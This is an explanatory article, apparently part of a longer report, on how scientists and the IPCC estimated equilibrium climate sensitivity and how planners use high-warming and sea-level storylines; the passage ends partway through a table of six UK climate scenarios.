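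The team used a bell curve to represent each of six feedbacks, including the basic increase in radiation from a warmer planet, water vapour, clouds, and snow and ice. They used observations, theory and detailed cloud simulations, and relied on global climate models only where other evidence supported them. The six sum to a feedback parameter of 1.30 W/m² per °C, with a standard deviation of 0.44, which corresponds to a median sensitivity of 3.1°C and a 66% range of 2.3 to 4.6°C. Clouds contributed most of the uncertainty, but there was now much stronger evidence that they amplify warming, as high clouds rise and low clouds over tropical oceans thin.

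**Observed warming.** For each candidate sensitivity, the team drew many random combinations of forcing, heat uptake and pattern correction, and calculated the warming each would have produced. A candidate's likelihood was higher when more of these results were close to the observed 1.03°C. The best fit was 3.8°C, but values from 1.9 to more than 20°C remained compatible with the record. This was the highest best fit of the three lines of evidence, although the warming record had supported the lowest values in 2013. Its range was also by far the widest, so it agreed with the other lines as much because it had become less precise as because its best fit had risen.

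The team estimated sensitivity from two past climates. At the coldest part of the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago, the world was 3 to 7°C colder than before industrialisation. Air bubbles in ice cores preserve the greenhouse gases of that time, and the most likely sensitivity was about 2.5°C. In a warm period about three million years ago, when the world was 1 to 5°C warmer than before industrialisation, the most likely sensitivity was 3.2°C. The main uncertainty was the size of the ice sheets for the first period and the carbon dioxide level for the second. Together the two periods favoured values between 1.5 and 5°C, and the ice age provided the best evidence against very high ones. The team also examined a much hotter episode 56 million years ago but left it out because the data were too uncertain.

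### Priors and tests for shared errors

The choice of prior had been one of the IPCC's reasons for giving no best estimate. Sherwood and colleagues placed a uniform prior on the strength of each feedback, allowing both positive and negative values. Because sensitivity is inversely proportional to the sum of the feedbacks, this prior gives less weight to very high sensitivities before any evidence is considered.

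As a test, the team switched to a uniform prior on sensitivity itself, up to 20°C. Using this prior means assuming, before seeing any evidence, that the feedbacks tend to cancel one another, which they found hard to justify. The switch raised the bottom of the 66% range by 0.2°C and the top by 0.6°C, a smaller effect than the choice of prior had in studies that used the warming record alone.

| Calculation | 66% range (°C) | 90% range (°C) |
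|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.6 to 3.9 | 2.3 to 4.7 |
| More room for surprises in each line | 2.5 to 4.0 | 2.2 to 4.9 |
| Without the evidence on feedbacks | 2.4 to 4.1 | 2.0 to 5.2 |
| Uniform prior on sensitivity | 2.8 to 4.5 | 2.4 to 5.7 |
| Uniform prior on sensitivity, without the evidence on feedbacks | 2.8 to 5.2 | 2.3 to 6.9 |
| Bounds from all the tests the team considered plausible | 2.3 to 4.5 | 2.0 to 5.7 |

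They did not count the fifth row among the plausible tests, because it would mean discarding most of the physical understanding of the climate. The ranges in the table are for effective sensitivity. For ECS, the baseline 66% range was 2.6 to 4.1°C, and it stayed between 2.4 and 4.6°C under the plausible tests.

The team then looked for mistakes that could affect more than one line of evidence. Some would partly cancel. For example, overestimating the cooling from today's aerosols would make the sensitivity inferred from recent warming too high, while overestimating the cooling from ice age dust would make the sensitivity inferred from that period too low. The team also considered whether modellers had tuned their models to match the observed warming, in which case the models could not serve as a separate check. To guard against this, they didn't use the models' own sensitivities as evidence.

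The team found one possible error that would bias two lines of evidence in the same direction. If carbon dioxide itself causes the uneven warming of the Pacific, the pattern will last. The pattern correction would then be too large, and so would the estimate of how much clouds amplify warming. To test the effect, the team treated half of the uncertainty in the correction as common to both lines. The 90% range from these two lines alone widened only slightly, from 2.2–6.9°C to 2.1–7.4°C, because each line also had larger errors of its own.

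That test changed the width of the uncertainty but left the central correction at 0.5. If the pattern were permanent, the correction would largely disappear, and the best fit to the warming record would fall from 3.8°C to about 2.5°C. The team considered a permanent pattern improbable. As a more drastic check, they left out whole lines of evidence one at a time. Removing the warming record, the ice age or the ancient warm period moved the ends of the 90% range by no more than 0.4°C, so the central result of about 3°C does not depend on the pattern correction. Accepting Lewis and Curry's narrow, low estimate from the warming record would be a harder test than leaving the record out, because it would pull the combined estimate down. Lewis later recalculated the whole assessment with different inputs.

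### Whether the assessment was an answer to AR5

The baseline calculation put the chance of a sensitivity between 1.5 and 4.5°C at 93%, and the other plausible calculations put it at 82% or more. The IPCC had given the same range a probability of only 66% or more. The chance of a value above 4.5°C was 7% in the baseline and at most 18% in the others, between the figures of under 5% and 22% that experts had disagreed over before AR5. Almost all the narrowing came from ruling out low values. The range from climate models alone, however, had widened from 2.1–4.7°C in CMIP5 to 1.8–5.6°C in the next generation.

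Sherwood and colleagues set out to answer how likely very high and very low sensitivities are, what the best evidence against them is, and where research could reduce the uncertainty. They did not present their result as a replacement for the missing best estimate. Their introduction cites AR5's range but does not mention that AR5 gave no best estimate, and they wrote that the baseline calculation was "not primarily intended to represent a best or consensus estimate".

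Five of the team were more direct in a Carbon Brief article, *Why low-end 'climate sensitivity' can now be ruled out* (Forster, Hausfather and colleagues, 2020). They called the divergence between the lines of evidence at the time of AR5 "worrying" and said that scientists had worked since 2013 to explain it. They described their study as a product of that effort and gave "a best estimate of slightly above 3C".

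## How the 2021 report arrived at 3°C again

In 2021 the IPCC gave a best estimate too. The physical-science volume of its sixth report (AR6) put ECS at 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C, half as wide as in AR5, and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity* (Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues, 2021) goes through four lines of evidence in section 7.5 and then combines them. Piers Forster, who coordinated the chapter with Trude Storelvmo, had also helped lead part of the joint assessment by Sherwood and colleagues. The two results are close, but the methods differed. The IPCC team calculated some of the inputs and settled the final numbers by judgement, using a rule simple enough to follow by hand.

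### The four lines of evidence

| Line of evidence | Central value (°C) | Likely (°C) | Very likely (°C) | Extremely likely (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback physics | 3.4 | 2.5 to 5.1 | 2.1 to 7.7 | none given |
| Observed warming | 2.5 to 3.5 | above 2.2 | above 1.8 | above 1.6 |
| Past climates | 3.3 to 3.4 | below 4.5 | above 1.5 | below 8 |
| Relations across models | 2.4 to 3.3 | none given | 1.5 to 5.0 | none given |
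| Combined | 3 | 2.5 to 4.0 | 2.0 to 5.0 | none given |

Some entries are ranges and others are one-sided limits, and the two are not directly comparable. A very likely range leaves out 5% of the probability at each end, while a very likely limit leaves out 10% at one end. An extremely likely limit therefore corresponds to one end of a very likely range, as the IPCC noted beside its chart of these results. The 1.6°C limit from observed warming can be compared with the 2.1°C lower end of the very likely range from feedback physics.

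**Feedback physics.** The team used bell curves for both the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, centred on 3.93 W/m² with a standard deviation of 0.47, and the feedback parameter, centred on 1.16 W/m² per °C with a standard deviation of 0.40. They treated the two as independent and divided the first by the second. The median is 3.4°C, and the division extends the top of the very likely range to 7.7°C. In climate models, the forcing and the feedbacks are correlated in a way that partly cancels. Assuming the same correlation in the real climate would narrow the range by 14%, but nobody has firmly established a physical reason for it, so the team kept the wider range.

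The team estimated sensitivity from observed warming using the same energy-budget formula as Otto and colleagues, with newer inputs. Between 1850–1900 and 2006–2019, the world warmed by 1.03°C, forcing grew by 2.20 W/m² and heat uptake grew by 0.59 W/m². The planet was radiating an extra 1.61 W/m² to space, or 1.56 W/m² per °C of warming. Dividing the 3.93 W/m² forcing from doubled CO₂ by 1.56 gives a sensitivity of 2.5°C. The very likely range was 1.6 to 4.8°C.

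That result does not account for the pattern effect, so the team tried two corrections. The first, based on models that simulate their own oceans, reduces the feedback parameter by about 0.1 and gives a median ECS of 2.7°C, with a very likely range of 1.7 to 5.9°C. The second, based on models supplied with observed sea temperatures, reduces the parameter by about 0.5 and gives a median of 3.5°C. The bottom of the very likely range stays at 1.7°C, but the top rises to 13.8°C.

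A new American model, GFDL-CM4.0, shows why the historical warming record cannot exclude high values. Its ECS is 5.0°C, but the energy-budget formula gives only 1.8°C from the model's own simulated history. For a British model with an ECS of 5.5°C, the formula gives 4.1°C. The IPCC therefore used observed warming only to set lower limits, which are cautious because it calculated them without any pattern correction. It gave a range of 2.5 to 3.5°C for this line of evidence instead of a best estimate, because the answer depended too strongly on assumptions about future feedbacks.

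To estimate climate sensitivity from past climates, the team averaged published estimates separately for the last ice age and for warm periods more than about 2.5 million years ago, then averaged the two results to get 3.4°C. Averaging every study that allowed for several sources of uncertainty gave 3.3°C. No study since AR5 had a range starting below 1.6°C, which supported a very likely lower limit of 1.5°C.

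The upper ends of the studies' ranges averaged 4.4°C for the ice age and 4.9°C for the warm periods, and the team chose 4.5°C as a likely upper limit. They had only medium confidence in this limit because many studies of the repeated cycles between ice ages and warmer intervals gave higher values, in one case 10.2°C. The team distrusted those studies because it is hard to estimate how the ice sheets affected the energy balance during the cycles.

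**Relations across models.** The fourth method is called an emergent constraint. Researchers look across many climate models for a relation between ECS and something measurable on the real Earth, then use the measurement to estimate ECS. For example, models with a high ECS tend to simulate more warming since the 1970s, a period when aerosol cooling changed relatively little. One study combined this relation with the warming observed from 1975 to 2019 and estimated an ECS of 2.6°C, with a very likely range of 1.5 to 4.0°C.

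The method can mislead, because thousands of relations between model outputs are statistically significant by chance. The IPCC team relied on seven studies that used global or near-global temperature or the planet's energy budget. They left out a group of studies on tropical low clouds, whose best estimates were 3.5 to 4°C. Those studies test one feedback and assume that the models simulate all the others correctly. Leaving them out favoured a lower answer, keeping the central values for this line of evidence at 2.4 to 3.3°C.

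None of the studies in either group had a very likely upper bound above 5°C, and several had bounds as low as 4°C. Multiplying their probabilities would have given a much narrower range. The team decided against this because many of the studies reused the same models and the method was still young. Instead, they used their judgement to widen the range to 1.5–5°C.

### The rule for combining them

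The IPCC team combined the lines of evidence using two principles stated in words, whereas Sherwood and colleagues had multiplied likelihoods. First, if two independent lines of evidence each make a value improbable, the value is even less probable given both. Second, if one line makes a value improbable and another cannot exclude it, the value remains improbable. The combined range should therefore be close to the narrowest range from any single line, even when the lines are partly dependent.

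The team rounded to the nearest half degree, as earlier reports had done. They set the bottom of the very likely range at 2°C, which feedback physics and the warming record both supported. They set the top at 5°C, based on relations across models, since the other three lines of evidence allowed higher values. They checked this against the statistical combination by Sherwood and colleagues, which also puts the 95th percentile close to 5°C without using those relations.

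The report chose 3°C as its best estimate because the central values from all four lines of evidence were close to 3°C or at least not inconsistent with it. The midpoints of the four central values in the table average 3.15°C. An ECS of 3°C implies a feedback parameter of 1.3 W/m² per °C, slightly larger than the 1.16 from feedback physics alone.

The evidence for the likely range was partly missing or one-sided, so the team placed each end about halfway between the best estimate of 3°C and the matching end of the very likely range of 2 to 5°C. This gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. The interpolation is sensible, because a lopsided curve with its median at 3°C, 5% of its probability below 2°C and 5% above 5°C has a likely range of about 2.4 to 4.0°C.

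The IPCC calculated the range based on feedback physics and the basic estimate based on observed warming. It used judgement to decide which studies to count, how much uncertainty to add to them and what the combined numbers should be. It published no probability distribution for the combined ECS in this part of the report, so readers cannot rerun the combination with different inputs the way they can with the calculation by Sherwood and colleagues.

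The IPCC's likely range is close to the 2.6 to 4.1°C that Sherwood and colleagues gave for ECS. Its very likely range is wider than their baseline 90% range but narrower than the one covering all their plausible tests. *Addressing misconceptions about climate sensitivity research* (2025), a post on Judith Curry's blog, concluded that AR6 had approximately adopted the approach and range of Sherwood and colleagues. This is fair for the range but only partly fair for the approach, since the IPCC added a fourth line of evidence and did no joint calculation. The two assessments shared people and much of the evidence, so their agreement should not count as two separate confirmations.

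### Why confidence differs between the two ends

All four lines of evidence helped to exclude an ECS below 1.5°C, and the IPCC called it virtually certain (a chance of at least 99%) that ECS is higher. Several lines would have to be wrong in the same direction for the lower bound to be wrong. The warming record sets no upper limit, feedback physics allows more than 7°C, and past climates give an upper limit that is only likely. The 5°C bound depends on a new method and on the calculation by Sherwood and colleagues. The IPCC therefore had high confidence in the lower end of the very likely range and medium confidence in the upper end.

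People quoting the range can easily leave out this difference in confidence. In its corrections to AR6, the IPCC replaced a version of the finding without confidence ratings with the wording of the Summary for Policymakers, which rates the 2°C and 5°C ends separately.

The team also considered adding a margin for errors that nobody had thought of. They decided against it because they had already widened the ranges for individual lines of evidence and thought it improbable that all the lines were biased together. That reasoning is stronger for low values than for high ones, because fewer lines bear on high values. Freeman, Wagner and Zeckhauser had argued in 2015 that a wide range with no central value could be bad news. By the same logic, the 2021 result was better news at both ends of the range, but the team stated that it could not rule out values above 5°C.

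### Climate models that ran hot

Earlier assessments used the sensitivities of climate models as direct evidence, and the reports up to 2001 relied mainly on them. The AR6 team stopped using them this way. By then a new generation of models, from the sixth phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP6), had produced some very high values. The second draft of the chapter, *The Earth's energy budget, climate feedbacks, and climate sensitivity* (Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues, 2020), gave the following comparison.

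| | CMIP5 models | CMIP6 models |
|---|---|---|
| Range of ECS | 2.0 to 4.7°C | 1.8 to 5.5°C |
| Mean ECS | 3.2°C | 3.7°C |
| Mean TCR | 1.8°C | 2.0°C |

In some models the increase occurred because modellers had used laboratory experiments, field measurements and satellite data to correct how they simulated clouds outside the tropics that contain both ice and liquid water. The corrected clouds matched today's observations better but amplified warming more. A model can therefore simulate the present climate more accurately and still respond too strongly to carbon dioxide, if the corrected error had been offsetting another one.

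The IPCC left out the models' sensitivities mainly because model results already entered all four lines of evidence. Researchers use models to estimate past forcing, to convert local ice-age temperatures into a global average, to calculate the pattern correction, and to find the relations in the fourth line. Counting the models' sensitivities as well would use the same information twice. The IPCC had made the same objection to expert elicitations in 2013, but it still counted the models then.

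A second reason was that the set of models is not a random sample of possible climates. Modelling centres share code, so an error in one model may recur in several. They also adjust their models, or discard those that behave oddly, before anyone outside sees them. The first draft of the chapter, *The Earth's energy budget, climate feedbacks, and climate sensitivity* (Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues, 2019), mentioned a group that had tuned its model's ECS down from about 7 to 3°C to match the observed warming. About a third of the modelling groups in a large survey at least somewhat agreed that such tuning is acceptable. A model tuned this way is not independent evidence about ECS.

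The team compared the models with observations and found that the full historical record could not separate high-sensitivity models from low ones, presumably because strong aerosol cooling in some models offsets the extra warming from a high ECS. Aerosols have changed less since the 1970s, and over that period most models with an ECS above 5°C have warmed more than the real world. The few of these run for past climates also fell outside the observed temperature ranges. Models with an ECS below 2°C matched recent warming better, but the only one tested on past climates was at or beyond the edge of the observed ranges. The uneven warming of the Pacific may have temporarily slowed the real world's warming, which weakens the comparison with recent decades. The IPCC concluded that a model's ECS alone is not enough to call it implausible.

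The IPCC projected global temperature using emulators, which are much simpler models that reproduce the behaviour of complex ones. A typical emulator has one layer for the surface and upper ocean and another for the deep ocean, with heat passing between them. The IPCC calibrated its emulators to the assessed values of ECS, TCR and forcing, so the hot models did not push up its projected global temperatures. In 2013 it had adjusted only the near-term projection, by judgement, and used the complex models' results for the rest of the century.

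In AR5 and earlier reports, the range of ECS among the models was narrower than the IPCC's assessed range, so the model projections may have understated the uncertainty. In 2021 the models covered the whole very likely range and extended beyond it. The team still found the hottest models useful as detailed examples of improbable but dangerous futures.

The emulators corrected the global temperature figures in AR6, but other researchers could still download the model results and average them. Hausfather and colleagues warned in 2022 that some studies kept averaging all the models, which gives those that run hot as much weight as the rest. These averages project more warming than the IPCC's assessment supports.

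### The same answer in three drafts

AR5's second draft gave a central value for ECS, but the final version did not. AR6 included one from its first draft, dated 29 April 2019, which already had all the ECS numbers that the IPCC published two years later. That draft listed the study by Sherwood and colleagues as still in preparation. By the second draft, dated 2 March 2020, the study had been submitted to a journal.

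| | First draft, 2019 | Second draft, 2020 | Final chapter, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback physics, median | 2.9°C | 3.2°C | 3.4°C |
| Feedback physics, very likely range | 1.9 to 5.6°C | 2.0 to 6.4°C | 2.1 to 7.7°C |
| Observed warming, central value | none | 3 to 4°C | 2.5 to 3.5°C |
| Past climates, upper limit | 5°C (very likely range) | 5°C (likely) | 4.5°C (likely) |
| Relations across models, very likely range | 2 to 5°C | 1.5 to 5°C | 1.5 to 5°C |
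| Models' own ECS | extremely likely above 1.5°C | not counted | not counted |
| Combined best estimate | 3°C | 3°C | 3°C |
| Combined likely range | 2.5 to 4°C | 2.5 to 4°C | 2.5 to 4°C |
| Combined very likely range | 2 to 5°C | 2 to 5°C | 2 to 5°C |
| Confidence in the 5°C end | high | high | medium |

The combined numbers stayed the same even though the inputs kept changing. The median from feedback physics rose by half a degree, and the top of its range by more than two degrees. These changes may have been partly cancelled by others, since the central value from observed warming fell by half a degree between the second draft and the final chapter. Rounding to half degrees also hid small changes. The best estimate of TCR, which the team gave to the nearest tenth of a degree, rose from 1.7°C in the first draft to 1.8°C in the second. The final figure was also 1.8°C, the same as the most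 likely value that had been removed from the last draft of AR5.

The other explanation, which van der Sluijs and colleagues offered in 1998, is that assessors hold on to a familiar number while the reasons for it change. Forster and colleagues raised this possibility themselves in the first draft of AR6, asking whether the agreement around 3°C was "an expression of groupthink", with researchers subconsciously favouring evidence for a value that had long been the consensus. They answered by citing past challenges that had failed. In 1900 the Swedish physicist Knut Ångström argued that carbon dioxide already absorbed all the heat radiation it could, but scientists later showed that he was wrong. Several later studies argued for very low sensitivities, and one for a very high value, but none displaced the consensus.

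Those failures show that the estimate had survived criticism, but not that the team weighed the new evidence without favouring that estimate. Both drafts contained the question about groupthink. The final chapter dropped it but kept the history, changing "failed attempts" to "debates". The better evidence against anchoring is that the team abandoned the 1.5 to 4.5°C range, which had lasted much longer than any central value.

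The drafts also bear on the suspicion that the IPCC stopped counting models because they ran hot. In the first draft, models' own sensitivities already had a secondary role and contributed only a lower limit of 1.5°C. The team justified that limit by arguing that nobody had built a model with a lower ECS. It then had ECS values for only six of the new models, three of them above 4.5°C, so it knew of the problem but not its full extent. The second draft removed the row for models, and the combined estimate stayed the same.

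Forster and colleagues revised their confidence in the upper end of the range last. In the second draft, they still wrote that past climates and the relations across models helped rule out values above 5°C, but in the final chapter they wrote that it was not currently possible to rule them out.

Reviewers' comments on the second draft fill 266 pages of the IPCC's *Second Order Draft Review Comments and Responses*. Daniel Murphy, an American reviewer, called the chapter an impressive intellectual achievement and said its discussion of the evidence from feedback physics was balanced.

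### AR5's obstacles and AR6's answers

AR5's Technical Summary gave four reasons for not publishing a best estimate, and its chapters raised further objections to combining evidence. The next table shows what the AR6 team did about each obstacle.

| Obstacle in AR5 | Treatment in AR6 |
|---|---|
| Lines of evidence and studies disagreed on a best estimate | The team updated the warming record and the forcing and allowed for the pattern effect, after which the central values lay between 2.4 and 3.5°C |
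| Estimates from observed warming were less certain than they had seemed | The team used them only for lower limits |
| The most likely value varied with the data, the models and natural variability | The team used newer data and allowed for natural variability, which they estimated from models |
| The most likely value varied with the prior | The team did no Bayesian calculation of their own for the combined estimate |
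| Scientists had no agreed method for combining evidence | The team used verbal principles and judgement |
| Lines of evidence might share errors or be biased | The team judged a bias common to all of them improbable |
| Studies defined "best estimate" differently | None |

The first answer is the strongest because it rests on specific corrections that researchers had tested. The IPCC also acknowledged that AR5 had compared energy-budget studies with other evidence that measured warming differently. Correcting this removed part of the disagreement without requiring anyone to favor one kind of evidence.

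The team avoided choosing a prior, but they supported the 5°C bound with the calculation by Sherwood and colleagues, which needs one. With a uniform prior on sensitivity itself, that calculation puts the 95% point at 5.7°C, which would round to 5.5°C at half-degree precision.

The team did not state whether 3°C is the median, the mean or the most probable value, and it drew on estimates of different kinds. The 3.4°C from feedback physics is a median, while Sherwood and colleagues' figures for past climates are the values that best fit the evidence. The choice matters because, in the earlier example of a lopsided distribution, the median would round to 3.5°C and the most probable value to 3°C.

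## Storylines for warming outside the assessed range

The very likely range for ECS leaves about a 5% chance of a value above 5°C. AR4 concentrated on the consequences of its central estimate, but AR6 also included maps and figures for a planet more sensitive than expected, and for ice sheets that break up faster than its models project.

The IPCC's chapter on future climate gave two reasons for the change. Earlier reports had concentrated on the likely range partly because modelling centres had not designed their joint experiments to find the upper and lower limits of what could happen. The second reason was that a full risk assessment has to consider damage as well as probability, and the greatest risks may come from improbable levels of warming.

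### The IPCC's definitions

The Technical Summary of AR6 defines a low-likelihood, high-impact outcome as an event whose probability is low or not well known but whose effects on society and ecosystems could be large. A storyline is a plausible account of how weather or climate conditions could develop, especially where the risk is high. The IPCC also used the word for scenarios of future emissions and economic development, which can confuse readers.

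It recommended storylines for deep uncertainty, a term it took from a 2003 book by Lempert, Popper and Bankes of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Uncertainty is deep when experts or the people affected do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, which probabilities to assign, or how to value the possible results.

The IPCC's definition covers both outcomes that scientists have judged improbable after weighing the evidence and outcomes whose probability they cannot estimate. High climate sensitivity belongs mostly to the first group. The caption to the IPCC's *Figure TS.6* labels ECS values above 5°C "low-likelihood, high warming" and values below 2°C "low-likelihood, low warming".

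The IPCC also listed what would have to be true for ECS to exceed 5°C. Either past aerosol cooling or the pattern effect would have to be strong, clouds would have to amplify warming strongly, and reconstructions of past climates would have to be substantially wrong. The IPCC judged each condition unlikely or very unlikely. As a rough illustration, three independent conditions with a one-in-three chance each would occur together about 4% of the time, close to the 5% that the very likely range leaves above 5°C. The conditions are not fully independent, however, since the pattern effect works partly through clouds.

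### A high-warming storyline for low emissions

The IPCC built its warming storylines around global temperature rather than ECS, because temperature determines most regional effects. It used emissions scenarios called shared socioeconomic pathways (SSPs). SSP1-2.6 assumes strong emission cuts and SSP5-8.5 assumes very high emissions. The table shows warming in 2081–2100.

| | SSP1-2.6 | SSP5-8.5 |
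|---|---|---|
| Best estimate, compared with 1850–1900 | 1.8°C | 4.4°C |
| Very likely range, compared with 1850–1900 | 1.3 to 2.4°C | 3.3 to 5.7°C |
| Best estimate, compared with 1995–2014 | 0.9°C | 3.5°C |
| High-warming storyline, compared with 1995–2014 | 1.5°C | 4.8°C |
| Storyline: northern land | 2 to 3°C over much of Eurasia and North America | more than 6°C over most land outside the tropics |
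| Storyline: Arctic | more than 4°C | more than 10°C |

The storyline for SSP1-2.6 starts from the top of the very likely range, 2.4°C above 1850–1900. Governments that cut emissions as sharply as this scenario assumes would expect to keep warming below 2°C, but in this storyline they fail because the climate responds more strongly than the best estimate implies. The IPCC also noted that a high-warming storyline would bring 2.5°C or more even if countries kept to a carbon budget that would likely limit warming to 2°C.

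The IPCC then mapped the global figure in two ways. First, it scaled up the average warming pattern of the CMIP6 models until the global average rose from 0.9 to 1.5°C, which increases the warming everywhere by about two thirds. This assumes that the pattern keeps its shape as the world gets hotter, which the IPCC said was hard to test at high levels of warming. Second, it averaged the five models whose global warming came closest to 1.5°C. These showed less warming than the best estimate around the North Atlantic and in parts of the Arctic, and more over the tropical oceans and around Antarctica. Both maps have the same global average, but a planner in Iceland would draw different conclusions from them.

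Another storyline uses models that warm by more than the very likely range. For SSP1-2.6 it averages four models, which warm the Arctic by more than 6°C and northern land by more than 3°C compared with 1995–2014. All four contain versions of the atmosphere model developed by Britain's Met Office, so they provide much less evidence than four independent models would. Like most hot models, they also tend to overestimate the warming observed so far. The IPCC called this storyline extremely unlikely but did not rule it out.

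The IPCC contrasted its storylines with maps that show the highest and lowest rainfall change from any model at each location. Such a map does not show a possible future, because the value for Spain may come from one model and the value for Morocco from another. A storyline keeps the regions consistent with one another, which matters to anyone with risks in several places, such as a food importer or an insurer. But a high-warming storyline is not a worst case for every region, because the hottest models do not produce the largest rainfall changes everywhere.

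The IPCC did not assess low-warming storylines, although it noted that the lower end of the range is as likely as the upper end. A critic could fairly call this selective. High-warming storylines deserve more effort if damage rises faster than temperature, but the IPCC could have included one low-warming map for comparison.

Some AR6 storylines don't depend on high climate sensitivity. The IPCC had medium confidence that the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm water northwards, would not collapse abruptly before 2100. If it did collapse, the tropical rain belt would probably shift south and the African and Asian monsoons could weaken. The IPCC also considered a series of large volcanic eruptions. Such a series has occurred within the past 2,500 years, and another would alter this century's climate whatever the ECS.

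### Sea level in 2007 and 2021

The IPCC had faced a similar choice about sea level in 2007. AR4 projected a rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the 2090s, compared with 1980–1999, across its six emissions scenarios. The third report had given 0.09 to 0.88 metres by 2100, so a reader comparing the two could conclude that the danger had shrunk. But the 2007 range left out future rapid changes in ice flow, although satellites had already shown glaciers speeding up in Greenland and West Antarctica.

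The IPCC stated the omission next to the figures. It added that ice flow could contribute another 0.1 to 0.2 metres of sea level rise if this contribution grew in proportion to warming, and that larger values could not be excluded. It said it knew too little to give a best estimate or an upper bound.

In 2007, Oppenheimer and colleagues criticized the IPCC's emphasis on consensus, which they thought led assessors to set aside poorly understood processes. They used the ice sheets as an example. They wanted the IPCC to weigh evidence from observations, past climates and theory about as heavily as computer models when it estimates uncertainty.

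In AR6, the likely range for sea level rise by 2100 under SSP5-8.5 reached about 1 metre, compared with 1995–2014. The IPCC again left out the poorly understood ice processes, because the likely range included only processes that it could project with at least medium confidence. This time, though, it also gave estimates that included them, which reached 1.6 metres at the 83rd percentile and 2.3 metres at the 95th. The top of the likely range is also an 83rd percentile, so including these processes raises the comparable figure by about 0.6 metres. In the Summary for Policymakers, the IPCC told governments that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 under very high emissions.

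The IPCC had low confidence in these percentiles, although they look like ordinary probabilities. They are based partly on a structured survey of experts and partly on a model in which tall ice cliffs collapse. In its later Synthesis Report, the IPCC drew the 83rd percentile as a dashed line on the same graph as its main projections, and explained in the caption that the line was not part of a likely range. Officials can therefore see the high case alongside the central one, which they could not do with the 2007 projections.

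The IPCC described step by step how such a rise in sea level could happen. Under strong warming, meltwater fills cracks in the floating ice shelves around Antarctica and splits the shelves apart, while warmer seawater thins them from below. The shelves hold back the glaciers behind them, which speed up once the shelves are gone. Where the bedrock slopes down inland, a retreating glacier exposes thicker ice, which flows out faster still. Tall cliffs at the ice edge may then collapse under their own weight. In Greenland, a change in summer winds could bring more years like 2019, when the ice sheet lost a record of more than 500 billion tonnes.

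These processes all depend on the same warming, so they would tend to occur together, which a table of separate uncertainties would not show. A very high sea level rise could result from one or two Antarctic processes at the top of their plausible ranges, or from several at moderate strength.

The IPCC considered Thwaites Glacier in West Antarctica the best place to look for early signs of faster sea-level rise, which scientists might see within a few decades. The glacier is retreating towards deeper bedrock and would reach it in about 30 years at its present rate. The IPCC also noted that the timing of a 1-metre rise is more uncertain than whether it will happen, since the sea eventually passes that mark in any future warming scenario, over centuries to millennia.

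Other researchers have attached probabilities to sea-level rise. A 2024 study by Horton and Grandey gave a very likely range of 0.5 to 1.9 metres by 2100 under high emissions. The upper end is close to the IPCC's "approaching 2 metres", but here it is the top of a 90% range. To produce such a range, researchers have to decide how much weight to give the ice processes that the IPCC declined to weigh.

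### Planning without an agreed probability

Planners cannot use a storyline without a probability to calculate the social cost of carbon, but they can use it to stress-test a plan. They assume that the storyline happens and work out which parts of a plan designed for the central projection would fail, when, and what a remedy would cost. They can then look for changes that would make failure less costly. Methods for deciding under deep uncertainty generally favour plans that work acceptably in many possible futures, and plans that can be changed later, over the plan that is best for a single expected future.

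In an invented example, a port authority has three options. A 1-metre sea wall costs 100 million, but if the sea rises by 2 metres, the port must replace it with a higher wall for another 200 million. A 1-metre wall on stronger foundations costs 110 million, and the port can raise it later for 90 million. Building a 2-metre wall now costs 200 million. Leaving aside interest and flood damage, the three options cost 100, 110 and 200 million respectively if the sea rises by 1 metre, and 300, 200 and 200 million if it rises by 2 metres.

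| Option | Cost if the rise stays below 1 metre | Cost if the rise is 2 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 1-metre wall | 100 million | 300 million |
| 1-metre wall on strong foundations | 110 million | 200 million |
| 2-metre wall | 200 million | 200 million |

The strong foundations cost 10 million extra if the sea stays low and save 100 million if it does not, so they are worth buying if the chance of the higher rise is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. The port therefore needs to judge only whether the chance is above or below 9%, without agreeing on an exact probability. The IPCC noted that "likely" allows a chance of up to 16% that the sea rises above the top of the range, and suggested that planners with little tolerance for risk, such as those protecting cities or critical infrastructure, might consider higher values. A vivid storyline can't replace this judgement about probability, because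 someone who thinks the chance is 1 in 1,000 should still buy the ordinary wall.

London's flood defences follow similar reasoning. The Thames Estuary 2100 plan took account of H++, an extreme sea-level scenario that British scientists published in 2009. According to the Climate Change Committee, which advises the UK government, the plan identified decision points based on observed changes in the climate. Planners have already worked out the expensive upgrades but can postpone them until sea level or another measure passes a set threshold. The extreme scenario influenced the order of decisions without committing the city to pay for the worst outcome now.

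There is less evidence that planners use such scenarios outside coastal planning. *High-Impact Low-Likelihood Climate Scenarios for Risk Assessment in the UK* (Arnell, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) found that planners had widely adopted only the extreme sea-level scenario, and listed the United States, the Netherlands, France, Belgium and Denmark as other users. Britain also has H++ scenarios for other hazards, including a heat scenario in which the Climate Change Committee could not rule out 48°C days in England. Several British agencies advise planners to consider a "credible maximum" for some investments, but planners had few scenarios they could apply. In 2021 a House of Lords committee concluded that British risk planning was biased against improbable, high-impact risks.

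This gives some support to the objection that officials will ignore a storyline without a probability. Sea level may be the exception because it is unusually easy to plan for. A sea wall lasts for many decades, its designers need one height, and the sea is rising anyway, so the extreme case differs from the expected one mainly in timing. A heatwave or a collapse of ocean currents gives designers no such single figure to work from.

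Planners who do use a high case may turn it into a new central number. Climate Change Post (2022) describes high-end sea-level estimates that experts had calculated under two different assumptions. Because ranges complicate planning, the experts advised practitioners to average the lower and upper results. The average matches neither assumption, and someone who receives only that figure cannot tell that it combines two answers to an open question.

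### Six scenarios for the United Kingdom

Arnell, Hawkins and colleagues published their study in December 2025 to fill the gap they had found. The team included Ted Shepherd, who had called in 2013 for best and worst cases. The study describes six ways the British climate could move outside the range of conventional projections by 2100.

| Scenario | Cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Enhanced global warming | Very high emissions, high climate sensitivity or extra carbon released by nature | Global warming well above 4°C by 2100 |
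| Rapid aerosol cuts | Cleaner air removes the masking of greenhouse warming | Up to 0.75°C of extra warming in the UK, peaking in 2040 and gone by 2100 |
| Volcanic eruption | A tropical eruption on the scale of Tambora in 1815 | Up to 2.5°C of cooling and 20% less rain, fading over five years |
| Stronger Arctic warming | A weaker winter jet stream, further south | Winters 1.5°C colder by 2100 than otherwise |
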